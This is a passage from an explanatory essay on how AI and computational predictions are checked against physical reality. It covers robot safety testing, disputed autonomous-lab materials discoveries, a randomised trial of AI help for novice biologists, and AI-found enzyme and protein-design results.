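Each of these tests leaves something out. A dummy on a moving platform can cross the road at the same speed fifty times, which is ideal for comparing two cars, but it doesn't hesitate, look at the driver or turn back for a ball. A force sensor measures how hard a robot pushes but not whether the push hurts, so the limit came from tests on people. In the study behind many of the ISO limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 100 adult volunteers at 29 points of the body and stopped when the pressure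 became painful. This was ethical because pain begins well before injury. Relying on these volunteers makes the limits less certain for children and frail people, both of whom a household robot is likely to meet.

Real accidents provide test cases that researchers are not allowed to stage. In a 2021 study, Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in the place of one of the cars. It avoided every crash in which it replaced the car that had started it. Using real crashes meant that the company could not invent easy situations. However, the other people in the simulation followed recorded paths or simple rules, and a real driver might have reacted differently to a different car. The company also chose roads in an area where it already drove. Later crash data from the same region agree with the result and support it better than more simulation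 would have.

Relying on field data also raises an ethical problem, because pedestrians have not agreed to take part. The data also comes late. Scanlon, who has worked on several of Waymo's safety studies, describes a "natural pause" between the first use of a technology and the evidence about its effect, while the vehicles accumulate miles. Even if a company can't shorten the pause, it can reduce the danger by starting with a few vehicles at low speed and expanding only when the record supports it. Similarly, a household robot might carry laundry for a year before anyone lets it carry boiling water.

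### Safety tests that only ask questions

Some safety tests need neither a robot nor a simulator. Google DeepMind's 2025 ASIMOV benchmark tests a model on questions about whether an action would be acceptable in a situation described in text or shown in a picture. Many of the situations come from hospital reports of injuries. People answer the same questions, and the score is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches theirs. The best result in the original study was 84.3%, for a model that also received a set of written rules. A later version added questions about videos.

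Such a test costs little to run, and it covers dangers that no laboratory would stage, such as mixing bleach with another cleaner or leaving a hot pan beside a toddler. Force measurements cannot detect that a model lacks information about poisons. The score is harder to interpret, because the 15.7% of cases in which the model and the people disagreed may include both trivial questions about manners and mistakes that would kill someone, and because the test's mix of situations differs from that of an ordinary home.

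It also checks only the model's answers. In a real kitchen, the same model would first have to notice the toddler while following an unrelated instruction, and then control an arm that might drop the pan anyway. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a gap between Claude models' written answers and their behaviour when controlling a simulated robot. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to keep a model away from robots, but passing it is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it controls one. Developers could learn more by turning the hospital reports into simulated scenes, then repeating the worst of them on a physical robot with a blunt knife and a doll.

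## How biology and materials science face the same problem

A language model can answer safety questions well and still control a robot badly. Chemists and biologists face a similar gap between computed answers and physical results. A program can predict that a crystal is stable, or pick out an unusual gene from a database, but someone then has to make the crystal or find out what the gene does. Physical trials of robots may not settle every question either. The best-known test of computed predictions in materials science used real powders and furnaces, and chemists still disputed what it had produced.

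### What it means to predict a material

Materials scientists predict whether a compound is stable by computing its energy. The usual method, density functional theory, gives an approximate solution to the quantum equations for the electrons in a crystal. Low energy alone isn't enough, because the same atoms may have an even lower energy as a mixture of other substances. If E is the compound's energy per atom and C is the energy per atom of the best competing mixture, the program computes

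margin = E − C,

and a negative margin means that the compound should be stable.

Suppose a candidate A₂B has a computed energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV, a tiny unit of energy) per atom. Its atoms could instead form the known compound AB, at −120 meV per atom, with one atom of pure A left over at zero. This mixture averages (2 × −120 + 0) / 3 = −80 meV per atom, so the candidate is stable by 20 meV per atom. An error of 40 meV per atom in the energy of either compound could reverse the prediction.

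Such errors are common. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) compared three public databases that each list around 100,000 compounds as stable. Of 31 compounds looked up in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. The calculations also assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, two elements may mix at random within the crystal, or the reaction may be too slow to finish. A prediction of stability is therefore a reason to try making a compound, but it doesn't show that the compound can be made.

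### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (November 2023) that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. For each target, the A-Lab's software proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones and chose a temperature. Machines weighed and mixed the powders, and robot arms put them into one of four furnaces, then took the product to be ground up and measured with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, so the software could compare the pattern with those of known and predicted compounds. If the target made up half of the product or less, another program proposed new recipes. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in all.

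Other chemists then examined the published X-ray data. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the compounds were new, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the rest were already in the scientific literature. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

Disorder matters because it can turn a predicted compound into a different material. Suppose the prediction puts iron atoms at one set of positions in a crystal and cobalt atoms at another. If the two elements instead share all these positions at random, the chemist may have made something that others have known for decades. Yet the ordered and disordered structures can produce almost identical X-ray patterns. Order adds only a few faint lines, which are especially weak when the two elements scatter X-rays similarly. In two compounds of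 aluminium, iron and cobalt that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, these lines would have been at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest line, so the team could not tell whether it had made the predicted structure or the disordered one.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied that "new" had meant new to their prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of them as successes and judged the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this second analysis.

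The success rate for the same 17 days of work is therefore 71% by the original count and 63% by the corrected one. Critics say it is zero if only compounds new to science count. Running more recipes would not settle this disagreement, which is about what the laboratory made and what counts as success.

In the correction, the team concedes the point about novelty but still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Its reason is that the databases contain only ordered structures, because the standard calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. The rule is reasonable for testing whether the recipes and robots can produce roughly the intended compound, but it is too lenient for a claim to have discovered a material.

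The weak points were the identification of the product and the search for earlier reports. The robots were not at fault, and because they mixed and heated real powders, the experiment left out none of the physics. Robot testers face a milder form of the same problem. When NVIDIA's scoring program accepted a bin of bottles that also contained an orange, anyone who watched the recording could see the mistake. Chemists cannot tell by looking at a grey powder which atoms have swapped places, so they depend much more heavily on the measurement.

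### How often predicted compounds form

A failed attempt doesn't prove that a prediction was wrong. Only 30% of the A-Lab's recipes worked, although the laboratory eventually made 63% of its targets. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets it never made. People produced two more compounds by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. The team traced only three failures to errors in the computed energies.

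Di Gianluca and colleagues later ran a stricter test without robots. They took 34 predicted three-element compounds from the databases, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight formed ordered structures, though two of these did not have the structure that the databases listed as most stable. The team learned only from a later, more thorough search that three of the eight were already in the literature. Most of the other 26 came out disordered or separated into several substances. By the strictest count, the work produced three new compounds. It also gave the first known structure of a fourth, which a 1974 paper had mentioned.

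The team could partly explain the failures. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, a negative margin in one of the databases and a structure that was stable in a simulation of atomic vibrations. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. These criteria look very useful, but the team derived them from these same results, so they need to be tested on other compounds.

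Success also varies greatly between types of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, all from a single family that chemists understand well. In another study, on sulfides and selenides, none of the 15 predicted compounds formed. Robot simulators similarly work better for some tasks than others, such as walking compared with handling soft objects.

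### Written answers and work at the bench

In biology, researchers have tested whether AI that helps people answer questions also helps them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The trial was about biosecurity, since an AI that teaches laboratory skills might also help someone do harm. One group of 77 participants could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

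| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The figures in the first row represent four people and five people, so they show no benefit but cannot rule one out. Detecting even a doubling from 6.6% would take more than 300 people per group, according to the formula for comparing two robot policies. The difference in the second row is also not statistically significant, but it comes close. Participants with AI did get further through most of the procedures. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

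Language models appeared to help much more with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is indirect. Still, anyone who had predicted the laboratory results from the written ones would probably have greatly overestimated the benefit.

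Poor manual skill explains only part of the gap. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one laboratory task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Current models are far stronger than those of mid-2025 and may give better advice, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of what a novice could do with AI now. The study design remains useful for testing newer models. A robot tester can run two policies from the same starting arrangement, but a person learns during the eight weeks and can't start again as a novice with the other kind of help, so the researchers had to compare groups of people.

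### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene is next to a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of proteins. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 sessions of AI agents, which sent 19 reports to people for review, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

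Anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm on a computer that the repeats exist, much as they could check a proof, because all the evidence is already in the database. The enzyme's function can't be confirmed this way, because it depends on what happens inside an infected cell. Laboratory work showed that the cell's machinery reads the repeats out as a set of distinct short RNAs. But Constantin reports that the team still had to find out whether the enzyme does anything and whether it uses these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), a web page that the company last changed on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown.

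Some biologists objected that the hardest work had barely begun. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, quotes the view that finding a strange cluster of genes is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what it does. This view seems right about the function, but it seems to undervalue the search a little. Biologists can't test a pattern nobody has noticed, and a program that reads a huge database in a day can give them much better candidates.

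The pattern's novelty is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found it and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denies that its team learned of the pattern from those conversations. No experiment on the enzyme could decide who found it first. As with the A-Lab, checking a claim of novelty requires a search of what other people already know, and unpublished work makes that search incomplete.

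### Where the likeness ends

The three fields share the need for a physical test, but the tests differ a lot:

| | Robotics | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per test | About four minutes at a conventional station | Hours to days with robots, often weeks or months by hand | Often days to months |
| Main costs | Operators' time, wear and broken objects | Ingredients, furnace time and analysis | Skilled work and living material |
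| Repeatability | The same start can lead to different results | Others can often measure the same sample again | Cells and people vary, so tests need comparison groups |
| Success | A high enough success rate | A correctly identified sample | A demonstrated function or effect |
| Simulators | Often good at ranking policies, poor at predicting success rates | Good for some families of compounds, poor for others | Useful for some protein designs, much weaker for unknown functions |

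A single robot trial is quick compared with an experiment in biology or materials science. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's creators, says that making a new compound by hand sometimes takes two weeks and sometimes fails after six months. But robot testers need hundreds or thousands of trials to estimate how often a policy fails. To show that a compound can exist, a chemist needs only one convincing sample and enough detail for others to repeat the work.

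This also changes how good a simulator has to be. Di Gianluca and colleagues got three new compounds from 34 attempts, or about 9%. That rate may be worth a chemist's time, since each failure uses up only a small sample and a compound only has to be discovered once, but a household robot that puts away 9% of the cups is useless. Materials scientists mostly use computation to choose what to try, which is closer to picking three promising robot policies out of twenty than to predicting how many cups a robot will break.

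Protein design has made this kind of selection much more efficient. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of one Claude model's designs for a certain target protein worked in the laboratory, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. The conditions differed, so the model's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Even at 40%, most of the designs failed, and laboratory tests were needed to find out which ones. But a researcher who needs one working protein would expect to find it after two or three tests at a 40% success rate, compared with 27 at 3.7%.

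Physical results also remain valid for longer in materials science than in robotics. If a sample really contains TiPt₅Si, one of the three new compounds, that will still be true next year, and a chemist in another country should be able to make the compound too. A robot's success rate may be out of date by next month if the developer updates the policy.

A sample also usually survives its test. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's results because its team had published the X-ray patterns, and in principle someone could measure the powders again with a better instrument. A robot trial is over within minutes and leaves only recordings. If the camera didn't show whether the cup cracked, and the cup has since been thrown away, nobody can find out. Robot testers therefore have good reason to keep complete video and sensor records, even for trials that look like obvious successes.

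### What automated laboratories change

Robots can take over much of the slow physical work. The A-Lab ran 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, far more than one chemist would normally manage by hand. Faster robot arms would not raise this number much if the furnaces are the bottleneck, since each sample stayed at its highest temperature for four hours.

Software can also speed up the analysis. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a language model analysed a contract laboratory's raw data on chemical samples in about 20 minutes. It put the purity of one sample at 96.4%, while the laboratory had found 96.33%. This agreement shows that the model could do the analysis, but it would not reveal a mistake in the measurements, because the model and the laboratory worked from the same data.

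Robots in automated laboratories still need testing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 automated scientific systems, distinguishes between the conditions the software ordered, the conditions that occurred and the conditions the instruments recorded. Suppose the software orders 2.0 g of a powder, but 0.1 g sticks to the container and never reaches the furnace. If the target compound doesn't form, the prediction may be wrong, or the mixture may have had too little of that powder. A robot that delivers 5% too little in every dose can produce hundreds of misleading results while appearing to work perfectly.

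Xu and colleagues point out that robotics researchers usually count completed tasks, while scientists want a valid measurement. One of their examples is the Mars rover Perseverance, which drove about 90% of 32.1 km using automatic navigation. This is good evidence of how well the rover drives, but it provides no information about the rocks it reached. Xu and colleagues propose reporting the number of actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. For the A-Lab, this would have meant reporting the 353 recipes, the 36 targets and the number of compounds that an independent check had found to be new.

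Speed can even make false discoveries more likely. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target. If the analysis wrongly reported the target in 5% of failed samples, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success for a target that never formed would be

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

In practice the errors may not be independent. If a known compound has nearly the same X-ray pattern as the target, the software may make the same mistake every time. Repeating the experiment won't expose the mistake, but a different kind of measurement might.

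The A-Lab's arms moved standard containers between fixed stations, which is much easier to test than putting away cups in a stranger's kitchen. A laboratory that used a generalist policy instead could handle more kinds of equipment, but its staff would need to know how often the policy spills a sample or confuses two containers. The staff could check the whole system by regularly having it make a well-known compound that chemists can make reliably. If the system fails to make the compound or misidentifies it, something is wrong with the robots, the ingredients or the measurement, and the staff should find the fault before they trust the results for compounds that nobody has made.
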